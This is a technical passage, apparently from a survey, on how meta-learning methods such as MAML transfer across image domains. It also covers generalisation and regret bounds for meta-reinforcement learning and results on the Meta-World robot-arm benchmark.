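Even very diverse training tasks may share a domain, meaning a kind of image, such as photographs of everyday objects. To test MAML on a new domain, researchers meta-train on one image collection, then adapt and test on another. Usually the first is miniImageNet and the second is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) notes that only three of miniImageNet's 64 training classes are birds, and that none of those three is in CUB.

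This is a larger shift than in the standard miniImageNet test, where the classes are new but come from the same broad collection of objects. On CUB, a model that has learned to separate very different objects must separate similar species. The bound based on total variation distance is uninformative in both cases, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### From everyday objects to birds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, compared four meta-learning methods with two pre-training baselines. Both baselines freeze a pre-trained network, as in Miranda and colleagues' comparison, and fit a new last layer to each test task in 100 updates. In the second baseline, this layer compares only the directions of feature vectors. The version of MAML they tested, first-order MAML, makes only a few updates on each task.

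The table shows percentage accuracy with five classes and five images per class, using an 18-layer network.

| Method | Birds to new birds | miniImageNet to new classes | miniImageNet to birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, new last layer | 82.9 | 74.3 | 65.6 |
| Pre-training, direction only | 83.6 | 75.7 | 62.0 |
| Prototypical networks | 86.6 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| Relation networks | 84.1 | 69.8 | 57.7 |
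| Matching networks | 84.5 | 68.9 | 53.1 |
| MAML | 83.5 | 65.7 | 51.3 |

The first and last columns use the same 50 test species, so the difference between them comes from the training images. When miniImageNet replaces birds as the training set, the first baseline drops 17 points and MAML drops 32, and the baseline moves from last place to first.

However, MAML's 14-point deficit on birds in the last column reflects both its difficulty with the new domain and how little it gains from a larger network. MAML is already 8.6 points behind the baseline on new miniImageNet classes. With a four-layer network, the two methods are about equal on those classes, at 62.7% for MAML and 62.5% for the baseline. The larger network adds 12 points to the baseline but only three to MAML.

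MAML did better than the baseline in another cross-domain test. Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on Omniglot without its Latin characters and tested it on EMNIST, which contains handwritten digits and English letters. With one image per class, MAML's accuracy was 72.0% and the baseline's was 63.9%. With five images per class, MAML's was 88.2% and the baseline's was 86.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the baseline overfitted the training characters because this experiment, unlike their others, did not use altered copies of the images.

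### Whether method rankings carry over

Setlur and colleagues compared how methods ranked on two tests. In their same-environment shoe test with 1,000 training tasks, prototypical networks came first with 86.6%, followed by methods that fit the last layer with ridge regression (85.6%) and with a support vector machine (85.1%). On new miniImageNet classes, these three ranked in reverse order, although less than two percentage points separated them. First-order MAML came last in both tests.

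Setlur and colleagues also tested the methods on about 700 unused images of each miniImageNet training class. The four meta-learning methods ranked as they had on the shoes, so the reversal is not simply a difference between shoes and everyday objects. Two pre-training methods that beat all four on new classes did worse than the best of the four on the training classes. On FC100, another image dataset, a higher learning rate in meta-training improved first-order MAML on the training classes, but a lower one improved it on new classes.

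Rankings on shifted tasks also differ from one another. When the shoe tasks used attributes absent from training, prototypical networks ranked first again. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, because this version of miniImageNet has only 20 test classes. Setlur and colleagues took two models whose true accuracies over 120 new classes differed by half a percentage point, and repeatedly compared them on 20 of those classes. The worse model scored higher in 15% of the comparisons.

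### Meta-Dataset and fine-tuned networks

A model can also train on several domains at once. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten image collections, including Omniglot, aircraft, fungi, textures and sketches. Each task takes its classes, usually five to 50, from one collection and has up to 500 support images in total. Eight collections supply different classes for training and testing. The other two, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, are used only for testing, so the benchmark covers both new classes and new domains.

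Triantafillou and colleagues used first-order MAML because the full version often ran out of memory. The number of classes varies between tasks, so the weights of its last layer start at zero on every task. They also introduced Proto-MAML, which sets the last layer's starting weights from the average features of each class, as in prototypical networks. It then takes gradient steps as MAML does. Proto-MAML outperformed first-order MAML by a large margin.

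*Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) tested Proto-MAML on a revised Meta-Dataset and on VTAB, a collection of varied image tasks with 1,000 support images each. VTAB's specialised tasks include classifying medical and satellite images, and its structured tasks include counting objects and judging distances. The table gives the accuracies, as listed in *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021). All three methods start from the same kind of 18-layer network, trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning takes 100 steps on each test task.

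| Test | Prototypical networks | Proto-MAML | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Dataset | 60.3 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| VTAB, all tasks | 40.2 | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| VTAB, natural | 44.0 | 45.7 | 52.4 |
| VTAB, specialised | 57.6 | 70.7 | 72.9 |
| VTAB, structured | 28.7 | 31.5 | 49.4 |

Proto-MAML and fine-tuning perform about equally on Meta-Dataset, where most test tasks come from familiar collections, but fine-tuning scores over ten points higher on VTAB. However, VTAB differs in the number of support images as well as in its domains. A model can benefit from many adaptation steps with VTAB's 1,000 support images, but not with five or 25.

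Larger images help meta-learning but do not close the gap on VTAB. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* reduced the memory needed for training so that the method Simple CNAPs could use more detailed images. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 73.9% on Meta-Dataset and from 44.7% to 51.4% on VTAB.

Big Transfer, which fine-tunes a much larger network after ordinary training on 300 million images, had the best overall results in the 2021 comparison. It led every other method by at least 7.8 points on Meta-Dataset and 14.4 on VTAB. However, it did worse on Omniglot and the sketches than CrossTransformers, a meta-learning method trained only on ImageNet.

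More recent work on several domains has mostly tested MAML on collections also used in training. In *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Topollai and Choromanska (2025) trained it on fungi, birds and aircraft, with one image per class. Its accuracy on new classes from these collections was 40.9%, 52.9% and 60.8%. Adding Omniglot and miniImageNet to the training data had little effect, changing each figure by at most 0.3 points.

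Results on unfamiliar collections are reported only for Tri-M, a method that adjusts the network with separate parameters for each domain. Its accuracy averaged 73.8% on eight familiar collections and 67.6% on five unfamiliar ones. This difference is a poor measure of the effect of changing domain because the collections vary so much in difficulty. Among the unfamiliar ones, accuracy ranged from 49.7% on MSCOCO to 94.3% on handwritten digits.

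Topollai and Choromanska note that large pre-trained models such as DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, also perform well on few-shot tasks, but do not include one in their comparison. Babu (2025), in *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures*, names computational chemistry, immunology and medical imaging as fields with too little data for pre-training at this scale. Babu uses MAML to train networks that generate the weights of other networks.

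### Features that do not transfer

One explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the model does not learn the features that the new domain requires from the training images. The clearest evidence is the pre-training baseline of Chen and colleagues, whose accuracy on the bird tasks is 17 points lower when its features come from miniImageNet than when they come from birds. The baseline fits a new last layer in the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from the features.

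The 2021 comparison supports this explanation more directly. The researchers removed all classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi, only about 3% of the images, from Big Transfer's training data. Accuracy on aircraft and birds fell sharply. Removing copies of the test images had a negligible effect, so the network had benefited from training on related classes, not from having seen the test images.

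Poor features cannot easily explain all the points MAML lost. MAML trained on the same miniImageNet images as the baseline but lost 15 points more, so a model can learn more useful features from those images than MAML's results suggest. Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* that choosing more varied tasks from the same images does not reliably help. Their tests included transfer from miniImageNet to CUB.

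### Too few or too small steps

MAML may also stop adapting too early. A few steps are enough on the training tasks, but the parameters may need to move further for a new domain, just as a shift increased the best step size in the one-parameter example.

Chen and colleagues tested this by giving MAML 100 updates on each test task, as many as the baseline. Its accuracy improved significantly, most of all when it was trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds. The initialisation was the same as before, so insufficient adaptation had caused part of the original shortfall. They conclude that MAML and matching networks fell behind the baseline because they lacked adaptation.

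The 2021 comparison offers the same explanation for Proto-MAML's results on VTAB, because Proto-MAML took very few steps in both training and testing. This evidence is weaker, since fine-tuning also differed from Proto-MAML in its starting weights and in how its settings were chosen.

The last layer's starting weights may make the first steps too small. The following calculation, which is not in the *Meta-Dataset* paper, shows how. Take a task with N classes and equally many support images of each, and let cₖ be the average feature vector of class k. If the last layer starts from zero, one gradient step of size α gives class k the weights

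(α/N)(cₖ − c̄)

where c̄ is the average of all the cₖ. Subtracting c̄ changes every class's score by the same amount, so it does not affect the prediction. Proto-MAML starts with the weights 2cₖ. Apart from a constant added to each class's score, first-order MAML therefore needs one step to reach a version of Proto-MAML's starting point that is smaller by a factor of α/(2N). With α = 0.1 and 50 classes, the factor is 0.001.

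The features do not change in that first step, because zero weights pass no gradient back to them. They change little in the next few steps unless meta-training has made the feature vectors very large. This may be one reason Proto-MAML did so much better.

More adaptation steps do not always improve accuracy. When Chen and colleagues fitted a new last layer to the features of prototypical networks, accuracy sometimes fell if the training and test classes were similar. Meta-training had prepared those features for comparison with class averages, not for a new layer. The Omniglot-to-EMNIST test also shows that MAML's few steps can be enough in a new domain, at least when both domains consist of handwritten characters.

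### Adaptation confined to the last layer

The third explanation concerns which layers change during adaptation. Research on feature reuse suggests that MAML mostly adapts its last layer, which could be a handicap if a new domain requires different features. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed BOIL, which freezes the last layer during adaptation and changes only the layers before it. They compared it with MAML and with ANIL, which adapts only the last layer, using a four-layer network and one adaptation step.

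The table gives percentage accuracy with five classes and five images per class. Cars is a collection of photographs of 196 car models.

| Training to test | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet to new classes | 61.8 | 63.0 | 66.5 |
| Birds to new birds | 69.7 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Cars to new cars | 53.2 | 62.0 | 75.2 |
| miniImageNet to birds | 53.1 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
| miniImageNet to cars | 44.6 | 46.6 | 50.6 |
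| Birds to cars | 41.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| Cars to birds | 32.2 | 38.0 | 45.9 |

BOIL is the most accurate in every row, and Oh and colleagues conclude that changing the features is crucial in a new domain. But BOIL also has an advantage when the domain stays the same. On new cars, it leads MAML by 22 points after training on cars and by only six after training on miniImageNet. On birds, training on miniImageNet instead of birds lowers accuracy by 15 points for both BOIL and ANIL, and by 17 for MAML. BOIL is therefore more accurate overall, but its drop in a new domain is not clearly smaller.

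ANIL's results also make it hard to blame the drop on adapting only the last layer. ANIL adapts only that layer, and it does better than MAML in all four cross-domain rows. The pre-training baseline of Chen and colleagues, which also changes only the last layer, had the highest accuracy on birds after training on miniImageNet.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suit BOIL better than the other two methods, but they say BOIL also performs better when each method has its own best settings. Even so, the comparison shows only that changing the features can help, not that MAML's accuracy drops because it barely changes them.

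### Whether gradient adaptation degrades more gracefully

Beck and colleagues argue that gradient steps are more reliable on unfamiliar reinforcement-learning tasks than a learned way of adapting. Finn and Levine's *Meta-Learning and Universality* (2018) made a similar claim earlier about supervised learning, that MAML's accuracy falls more gradually as tasks move away from those used in training. They tested sine waves and Omniglot characters that differed increasingly from the training tasks. MAML kept more of its performance than SNAIL and MetaNet, in which trained networks do much of the adaptation.

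Later results do not show a general advantage for MAML. In the 2019 comparison, replacing bird images with miniImageNet lowered MAML's accuracy by 32 points. The drop was smaller for the three meta-learning methods that classify images by comparing them with the support set (25 points for prototypical networks, 26 for relation networks and 31 for matching networks). In the shoe tests of Setlur and colleagues, all four methods, including first-order MAML, were about 12 points less accurate when the attributes were new. These experiments test the claim only indirectly, because most of the other methods compare features or solve for a last layer instead of using a learned update rule.

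Gradient steps look more useful on VTAB. Proto-MAML starts from the same kind of classifier as prototypical networks and then improves it by gradient descent, which adds 1.7 points on natural images and 13.1 on specialised ones. This suggests that the steps can be particularly useful in an unfamiliar domain. However, these tasks have 1,000 support images, far more than most few-shot tests.

*Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (Zhang, Li and Giannakis, 2025) gives a closer comparison between MAML and learned updates. Its method, MetaMiDA, still uses the gradient of the support loss, but a trained network determines how each gradient changes the parameters. If such learned updates were too specialised, their advantage over MAML should shrink in a new domain.

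The table compares MetaMiDA with the MAML results of Oh and colleagues, after training on miniImageNet and with five images per class.

| Test | MAML | MetaMiDA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New miniImageNet classes | 61.8 | 72.1 | 10.3 |
| Birds | 53.1 | 64.7 | 11.6 |
| Cars | 44.6 | 54.2 | 9.6 |

The advantage is about the same in all three rows, so MetaMiDA's learned updates transfer to birds and cars about as well as MAML's plain gradient steps. But the comparison does not isolate the update rule, because the number of steps also differed. MetaMiDA took ten steps on birds and cars, while MAML took one in the *BOIL* paper, the source of Zhang and colleagues' cross-domain figures for MAML.

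The extra steps probably do not explain the whole difference. MetaMiDA still reached 69.9% on new miniImageNet classes when it used one step instead of five in both training and testing. Zhang and colleagues do not report a one-step result for birds or cars, where extra steps may matter more.

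## Guarantees for meta-policies in reinforcement learning

Because a meta-policy collects its own support set, its adaptation includes exploration. How much risk an agent should take while exploring depends on when its rewards start to count. Beck and colleagues distinguish two cases. If rewards from the first few episodes on a new task don't count, the agent can take risks in them to find out what the task is. If every reward counts from the first step, any reward the agent gives up to explore reduces its total.

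### The Bayes-optimal policy as a benchmark

Suppose a goal lies somewhere on a half-circle around the starting point, with every position equally likely, and the agent earns a reward only at the goal. The agent does not know where the goal is in the first episode, so the best approach on average is to search along the half-circle until it finds the goal, then go straight to it in later episodes. This is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return over the task environment among policies that learn about the task only from experience. Its actions depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards.

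The regret of a meta-policy is how far its expected return on new tasks falls below that of the Bayes-optimal policy. It resembles the excess transfer risk, but is measured against the best possible behaviour, which a few gradient steps from one initialisation may be unable to produce.

*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) uses a stricter benchmark: the best policy for the test task itself. It assumes that the agent knows all M possible tasks exactly from training and only has to find out which one it faces. Even if every two tasks differ clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the total shortfall over E test episodes can grow in proportion to M ln E. More training tasks cannot remove this shortfall, because it comes from identifying the test task. The shortfall is much smaller if a single test can rule out many tasks. For example,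 if each test halves the candidates, about ten tests are enough for 1,000 tasks.

### Estimating the task environment and planning for it

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, asked how many training tasks are needed to make the regret small. They describe each task by d numbers, such as the coordinates of a goal, and assume the learner has these numbers for every training task, so the number of samples per task, n, does not matter. The learner estimates the density of the task environment by placing a small bell curve over each training task, then computes the Bayes-optimal policy for the estimated environment.

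The proof of the bound has three parts. Let H be the total number of steps the agent takes across all episodes of a new task, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1.

1. *From density to regret.* Let Δ be the total absolute difference between the estimated and true densities. Any policy's expected cost then differs between the two environments by at most HΔ. The learned policy is optimal in the estimated environment, so its regret in the true one is at most 2HΔ.
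2. *The width of the curves.* Wide curves blur the density, and narrow ones leave gaps between the training tasks. If the density changes at most in proportion to distance, curves of width h cause an error of order h from blurring and √(ln m/(m hᵈ)) from the random choice of tasks. The two errors balance at h = (ln m/m)^(1/(d+2)).
3. *The number of tasks.* With probability at least 1 − 1/m, the regret is at most of order H·V·(ln m/m)^(1/(d+2)), where V is the volume of the space of possible tasks.

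If we ignore H, V and constants, the last factor falls to 0.1 with about 9,100 tasks when d = 1, 117,000 when d = 2, and 31 trillion when d = 10. If nothing is known about how tasks vary, d is the total number of transition and cost probabilities. With only ten states, four actions and two possible costs, d is already 480, so the bound is useless unless the tasks have further structure.

Many environments vary in fewer than d independent ways, so Rimon and colleagues find the k directions in which the training tasks vary most and estimate the density only along those. The exponent then contains k instead of d. The bound gains a term for errors in finding the directions, which shrinks as m grows, and a term for variation outside them, which does not. The method finds only straight directions, so goals on a half-circle would still require both coordinates, although a single angle describes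 them.

In their experiments, a neural network learned the description of the tasks instead. They used VariBAD, a method in which a recurrent network infers the task from the agent's history, and added imaginary tasks sampled from the estimated density. On the half-circle, VariBAD trained on ten tasks failed on new goals with or without the imaginary tasks. With 20 or 30 training tasks, the imaginary tasks improved the return modestly. With 40, ordinary VariBAD was already near-optimal, which is far fewer tasks than the bound suggests are needed.

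Tasks can also have many dimensions but split into independent parts, as when an agent must find a goal in each of several rooms. In *MAMBA*, Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024) proved that if the learner estimates each part's density separately, the bound's exponent depends only on the dimension of one part, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of parts. With five rooms and one dimension per room, and again ignoring constants, bringing the bound to 0.1 takes about 1.8 million tasks, compared with about 190 million if the learner treats the five dimensions together.

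### The earlier bound based on stability

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, had earlier bounded the regret without estimating a density. Their learner has unlimited use of a simulator of each training task. It chooses the history-dependent policy that minimises the average cost plus a penalty that favours more random actions. The penalty limits how much any single training task can change the policy, so a stability argument like Maurer's applies. With the best penalty weight, the bound shrinks as m^(−1/4), whatever the dimension of the tasks.

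However, its constant can grow exponentially with H. Let q be the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same next state and cost under two tasks. Over H steps, the probabilities of a whole history can differ by a factor of q^H, and the number of tasks required grows as q^(4H). With q = 2, each step multiplies this number by 16, and 20 steps multiply it by about 10²⁴. If an outcome is possible in one task but impossible in another, q is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. This happens on the half-circle, where each task has its reward in a different place. Adding a little noise to every transition makes q finite but large.

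Tamar and colleagues also prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable without the penalty or further assumptions. They construct 2^H tasks, each with its own string of H binary digits, which the agent observes one digit at a time. The correct final action depends on the string. If all tasks are equally likely, a random sample of 2^H training tasks (about a million when H = 20) misses about 37% of the strings, and the agent can't learn the correct actions for those from training.

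The density bound grows only linearly with H but requires exponentially more tasks as d increases. It therefore better suits long tasks that vary in few ways, while the stability bound better suits short tasks whose possible outcomes overlap. If there are only M possible tasks, neither exponential dependence arises. Rimon and colleagues then count how often each task occurs in training, which gives a regret of order H√(M/m), apart from a logarithmic term.

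Neither result is a bound for MAML, because both assume that the learner finds the exact optimum over all history-dependent policies, which is rarely feasible to compute. MAML searches only the policies reachable from one initialisation by gradient steps, and may not find the best of those.

### Liu's three terms for a shifted environment

Both bounds also assume that new tasks come from the training environment. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, allows the environments to differ ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). The paper first appeared in October 2025, and Liu revised it in April 2026. It begins with supervised learning, where it bounds the expected gap by

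√[2σ²(I + D)/(mn)]

Here σ describes the spread of the loss and is at most ½ for losses between 0 and 1. I is the information that the initialisation and the adapted parameters contain about the training data, and D is the KL divergence between the data that the two environments produce. Without a shift, D is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier joint-training formula, which fails for new tasks because samples from the same task are not independent. Liu's version for reinforcement learning from stored data also divides by mn and has the same problem.

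The main reinforcement-learning theorem avoids it by treating each task as one unit. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of each later step, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). Let P be the training environment and Q the test environment. The average return on training tasks then exceeds the average return on test tasks by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of three terms:

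- √(2·KL(P‖Q)), the mismatch between the environments;
- √(2·I(w; training tasks)/m), the dependence of the initialisation on the training tasks;
- √((2/m)·Σᵢ I(wᵢ′; task i | w)), the dependence of each adapted policy on its own task.

Only the second term can shrink as m grows. Like the PAC-Bayes penalty, it shrinks only if the information in w grows more slowly than m. The first term does not depend on m, and the third stays about the same because it is an average over tasks.

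The third term can make the bound vacuous even for an ideal meta-policy. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and adaptation always finds it. Each adapted policy then contains ln 2 nats of information about its task. The third term is √(2 ln 2) = 1.18, so the bound exceeds the highest possible return even though the true gap is zero. A sharper constant for bounded returns would halve the bound, but it would be vacuous again with eight equally likely tasks.

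The proof suggests that the third term partly measures how useful it is to adapt to the right task, whereas Liu interprets it as a bias that remains even with unlimited tasks and no shift. The proof bounds the gap between the return on training tasks and the return that policies adapted to training tasks achieve on new tasks. It then equates the second return with that of policies adapted to the new tasks, which is not correct in general. For example, a policy adapted to a goal on the left fails when the goal is on the right. The theorem still holds if adapting to the new task is, on average, at least as good as using a policy adapted to a training task. This condition is mild, but it could fail after a shift so large that adaptation does harm.

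### Start states, dynamics and rewards

To show where a mismatch comes from, Liu splits it into three parts. For H steps, the paper gives the bound

KL(P‖Q) ≤ KL(start states) + H·max[KL(next states) + KL(rewards)]

where the maximum is over all states and actions. If only the dynamics change, the other two parts are zero. Total variation distance does not split in this way, although it has the advantage of never being infinite.

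Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.1 at each step in training and 0.2 in use. The divergence is only 0.037 per step, but it accumulates, and after 14 steps the mismatch term alone exceeds the highest possible return.

This example also shows a flaw in the split. Liu's theorem compares two distributions over tasks, but the proof of the split compares trajectories, assuming that each environment has a single set of dynamics. If every training task has a slip probability of 0.1 and every test task has one of 0.2, the environments have no task in common, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite, whereas the split gives 0.037 per step. The split therefore measures how much the agent's experience differs between the environments, and the theorem would need a new proof to use that measure.

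Even the divergence between trajectories can be infinite. This happens when training produces an outcome that is impossible in the test. Moving a goal is enough to cause this if it changes the reward at some position from always 1 in training to always 0 in the test.

### Adding weakly related tasks

To avoid infinite divergences, Liu also considers a test environment that contains only some of the training environment's tasks. Tasks come in pairs, and a coin toss decides which of each pair to use for training. The theorem bounds how much better the meta-policy does on a target task when that task is in the training set than when it is left out. The bound is the average over target tasks of

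(1/m̂) · Σᵢ √(2Iᵢ)/(1 − γ)

where m̂ is the number of training tasks that match the target, and Iᵢ is how much the result for pair i reveals about its coin toss. Iᵢ is never more than ln 2. In the supervised version, each term is also divided by √n, so more samples per task help.

Adding tasks that do not match the target leaves m̂ unchanged, so it may not improve the bound. A pair that does not contain the target has a result of zero by definition, so its Iᵢ is zero too. The extra terms in the sum therefore do not make the bound worse, although Liu warns that they may. The added tasks can do harm only by changing the initialisation.

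Some evidence suggests that adding a few training tasks can worsen generalisation. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) measured generalisation error on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The error rose as the number of training tasks increased from one to three, then fell as more were added. The paper also derives a bound from the curvature of the loss around the trained policy. A quantity used in the bound was similar in scale to the observed errors.

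### Adding noise to the gradients

Liu's last theorem covers a version of MAML that, like the method of Chen, Shui and Marchand, adds Gaussian noise to every adaptation step and every update of the initialisation. The expected gap is at most

√[2·KL(P‖Q) + (E₁ + E₂)/m]/(1 − γ)

where E₁ adds up the contributions of the updates to w and E₂ those of the adaptation steps on all m tasks. For a single parameter, each step contributes

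ln(1 + (step size)² · (gradient variance)/(noise variance))

With more parameters, the formula uses the covariance matrix of the gradients. E₂/m does not shrink as tasks are added, because every task contributes to E₂. E₁/m shrinks only if the number of outer rounds grows more slowly than m.

The noise has to be very large for this bound to be informative. For a policy with 1,000 parameters, 1,000 outer rounds and one adaptation step per round, E₂/m is 1,000,000 × ln 2 if the noise varies as much as the gradient steps do and the gradients of different parameters and tasks are uncorrelated. The bound is then more than 800 times the highest possible return. Lowering the bound to that return would take noise about 1,000 times as large as the variation in the gradient steps, which would probably prevent learning. Ordinary MAML adds no noise, so the bound is infinite.

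The assumption of bounded rewards is much easier to meet than that of finite divergence, because rescaling the rewards is often enough. Finite divergence requires that every kind of task in the training environment also be possible in the test environment.

### Convergence on the training tasks

Convergence guarantees, unlike generalisation bounds, concern whether the outer loop reaches a good solution for the tasks it trains on. They correspond to the training error in Fallah and colleagues' split.

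*Coreset-Based Task Selection for Sample-Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives such a guarantee for MAML in linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. MAML needs on the order of (d²/ε²) ln(1/ε) samples, where d is the problem's dimension, to come within ε of each task's optimal controller, apart from a bias caused by differences between the tasks. More rounds of training do not remove this bias. Training on a small, well-chosen subset of tasks can reduce the number of samples by a factor of up to ln(1/ε). The sample count does not show how many training tasks MAML needs to generalise to a new one. Quadratic costs are unbounded, so Liu's theorems do not cover this setting unless the costs are capped.

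### Certificates computed after training

The generalisation bounds of Tamar, Rimon and Liu apply to a learning method. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, February 2026) presents a way to certify a finished policy, however it was trained. The user chooses a required performance B, and the certificate guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the policy's expected performance reaches B on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks from the same environment.

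The method draws N fresh tasks and runs the policy many times on each. These runs, called rollouts, give a lower bound on the policy's expected performance on that task, which is wrong with probability at most b. Let k be the number of tasks whose lower bound is below B. Of the other N − k lower bounds, the certificate needs at least j to be correct. It finds ε by solving

Pr[X ≤ N − j] = Pr[Y ≥ j] − (1 − δ/(N + 1))

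where X counts successes in N trials with probability ε, and Y counts successes in N − k trials with probability 1 − b. Dividing δ by N + 1 allows the user to try every value of j and keep the best result.

For example, suppose that a robot must succeed at least 80% of the time. Take 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each, b = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lower bound for a task is its measured success rate minus √(ln(1/b)/2,000), or 0.068, so 868 successes are enough. Suppose that all 200 tasks pass, so k = 0. The chance that three or more of the 200 lower bounds are wrong is about 1.3 in a million, which makes j = 198 the best choice. The equation becomes

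Pr[X ≤ 2] = 0.0000485

and its solution is ε = 0.0715. With 99% confidence, the robot therefore succeeds at least 80% of the time on at least 92.8% of new tasks.

If the true success rates were known and all 200 were above 80%, the share would be 97.7%. The certificate gives a lower figure because it allows for the chance that some lower bounds are wrong and for the choice of j. Setting b to one in ten million raises the certified share to 94.9%, but each task then needs 890 successes. If ten of the 200 tasks fail at the original value of b, the certified share falls to 84.8%.

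None of these calculations depends on the size of the network or the number of states. Schnitzer and colleagues tested certificates on a grid world, two simulated walking robots and a navigation problem. The certified shares never exceeded the shares they estimated from ten million trajectories per environment, and were often close to them.

A certificate is essentially a test-set result with a confidence level, so it cannot show in advance how many training tasks a method needs. The tasks used to compute it must also be separate from the training tasks, or the policy could pass by memorising them. Schnitzer and colleagues' experiments used policies that stay fixed at test time, but certifying a MAML meta-policy would require each rollout to repeat the whole adaptation from the initialisation, including the exploration episodes.

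## How meta-policies perform on unseen tasks

A robot arm that has learned to push a puck to many places on a table might next have to push it to a new place or open a window. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) calls the first change parametric variation, because only the value of a parameter, the goal's position, is different. The second is non-parametric variation, because no continuous parameter turns pushing a puck into opening a window. Most earlier tests of meta-policies varied only one or two parameters, such as the direction in which a simulated robot should run, so they gave no evidence about new kinds of task.

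### Meta-World's ML1, ML10 and ML45

Meta-World contains 50 kinds of task for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pulling a lever. The positions of objects and goals vary within each kind. All 50 kinds share the same actions and observation format, so a single policy can attempt them all. The score is the success rate, where success usually means bringing an object within a few centimetres of its goal.

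Three of the tests measure how well a meta-policy does on new tasks:

- ML1 uses one kind of task. In the 2019 version, the policy trained on 50 sets of positions and then faced ten new ones.
- ML10 has ten kinds of task for training and five others for testing.
- ML45 has 45 kinds for training and five others for testing.

The policy's input doesn't include the goal's position or a label for the task, so the policy has to infer the position and the task by trial and error. Varying the objects' positions also makes memorisation harder. If doors always stood in one place and drawers in another, a policy could memorise which object belongs to which location.

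ML1 is close to the same-environment case that most of the theory covers. For ML10 and ML45, Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks instead of drawing both at random, so the held-out kinds of task are shifted, though less than they could have been.

### The 2019 results

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, from the original paper. RL² adapts through the memory of a recurrent network. PEARL estimates the task from its experience and gives the policy this estimate as an additional input.

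| Method | ML10, training | ML10, held-out | ML45, training | ML45, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25 | 36 | 21 | 24 |
| RL² | 50 | 10 | 43 | 20 |
| PEARL | 43 | 0 | 11 | 30 |

MAML did better on the held-out kinds of task than on the kinds it was trained on, probably because some of the held-out ones are easier. There are only five held-out kinds, so the result on a single one can change the average by up to 20 percentage points.

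ML10 and ML45 also hold out different kinds of task for testing. ML10 tests closing a door, opening a drawer, pulling a lever, placing an object on a shelf and sweeping an object into a hole. ML45 tests picking from a bin, closing a box, locking and unlocking a door, and inserting the hand into an opening. MAML's drop from 36% on ML10 to 24% on ML45 therefore does not show that more training tasks hurt its performance. Yu and colleagues suggest that more training tasks helped PEARL, but its rise from 0% to 30% could also be due to the change in test tasks.

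PEARL's lead on ML45 did not last. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) notes that PEARL performed much worse than the other methods in the 2021 revision of the Meta-World paper, with less than 3% success on ML10 after 100 million steps.

### A change of reward functions

A new set of reward functions replaced the original one between the two versions of the paper. The original reward for picking up and placing an object reached about 1,200 per step, while the new rewards stay between 0 and 10 for every kind of task. Researchers kept comparing results across the two sets, often without knowing it. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran several methods with both sets to find out how much this mattered.

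The clearest example comes from multi-task methods, which train and test on the same ten kinds of task. The paper that introduced MOORE reported a success rate of 88.7%, compared with 71.8% for an older method, Soft Modularization, but this 17-point lead came from the change of rewards. McLean and colleagues measured 83.2% for MOORE and 84.9% for Soft Modularization when both used the new rewards, and 61.4% and 71.4% when both used the old ones.

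Among the meta-learning methods, MAML performed about the same with either set of rewards. RL² matched MAML with the new rewards but fell to about its 2019 level with the old ones. McLean and colleagues attribute this drop to the raw rewards RL² receives as input, which make training difficult when they are very large. MAML uses rewards only to calculate how much better each action did than expected, and refitting the expectation to every batch keeps these values moderate.

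In the 2019 results, MAML solved 36% of the ML10 test and RL² solved 10%. Most of that difference probably came from the scale of the rewards, so the results are weaker evidence than they seemed that gradient steps work better than memory on new kinds of task.

### Ten, 25 or 45 kinds of training task

McLean and colleagues also created ML25, an intermediate test with 25 kinds of training task. They chose 12 kinds that agents trained on all 50 had solved and 13 that those agents had not solved. MAML had ten episodes to adapt to each test task, and the experiments used ten random seeds. MAML performed about the same with 10, 25 and 45 kinds of training task.

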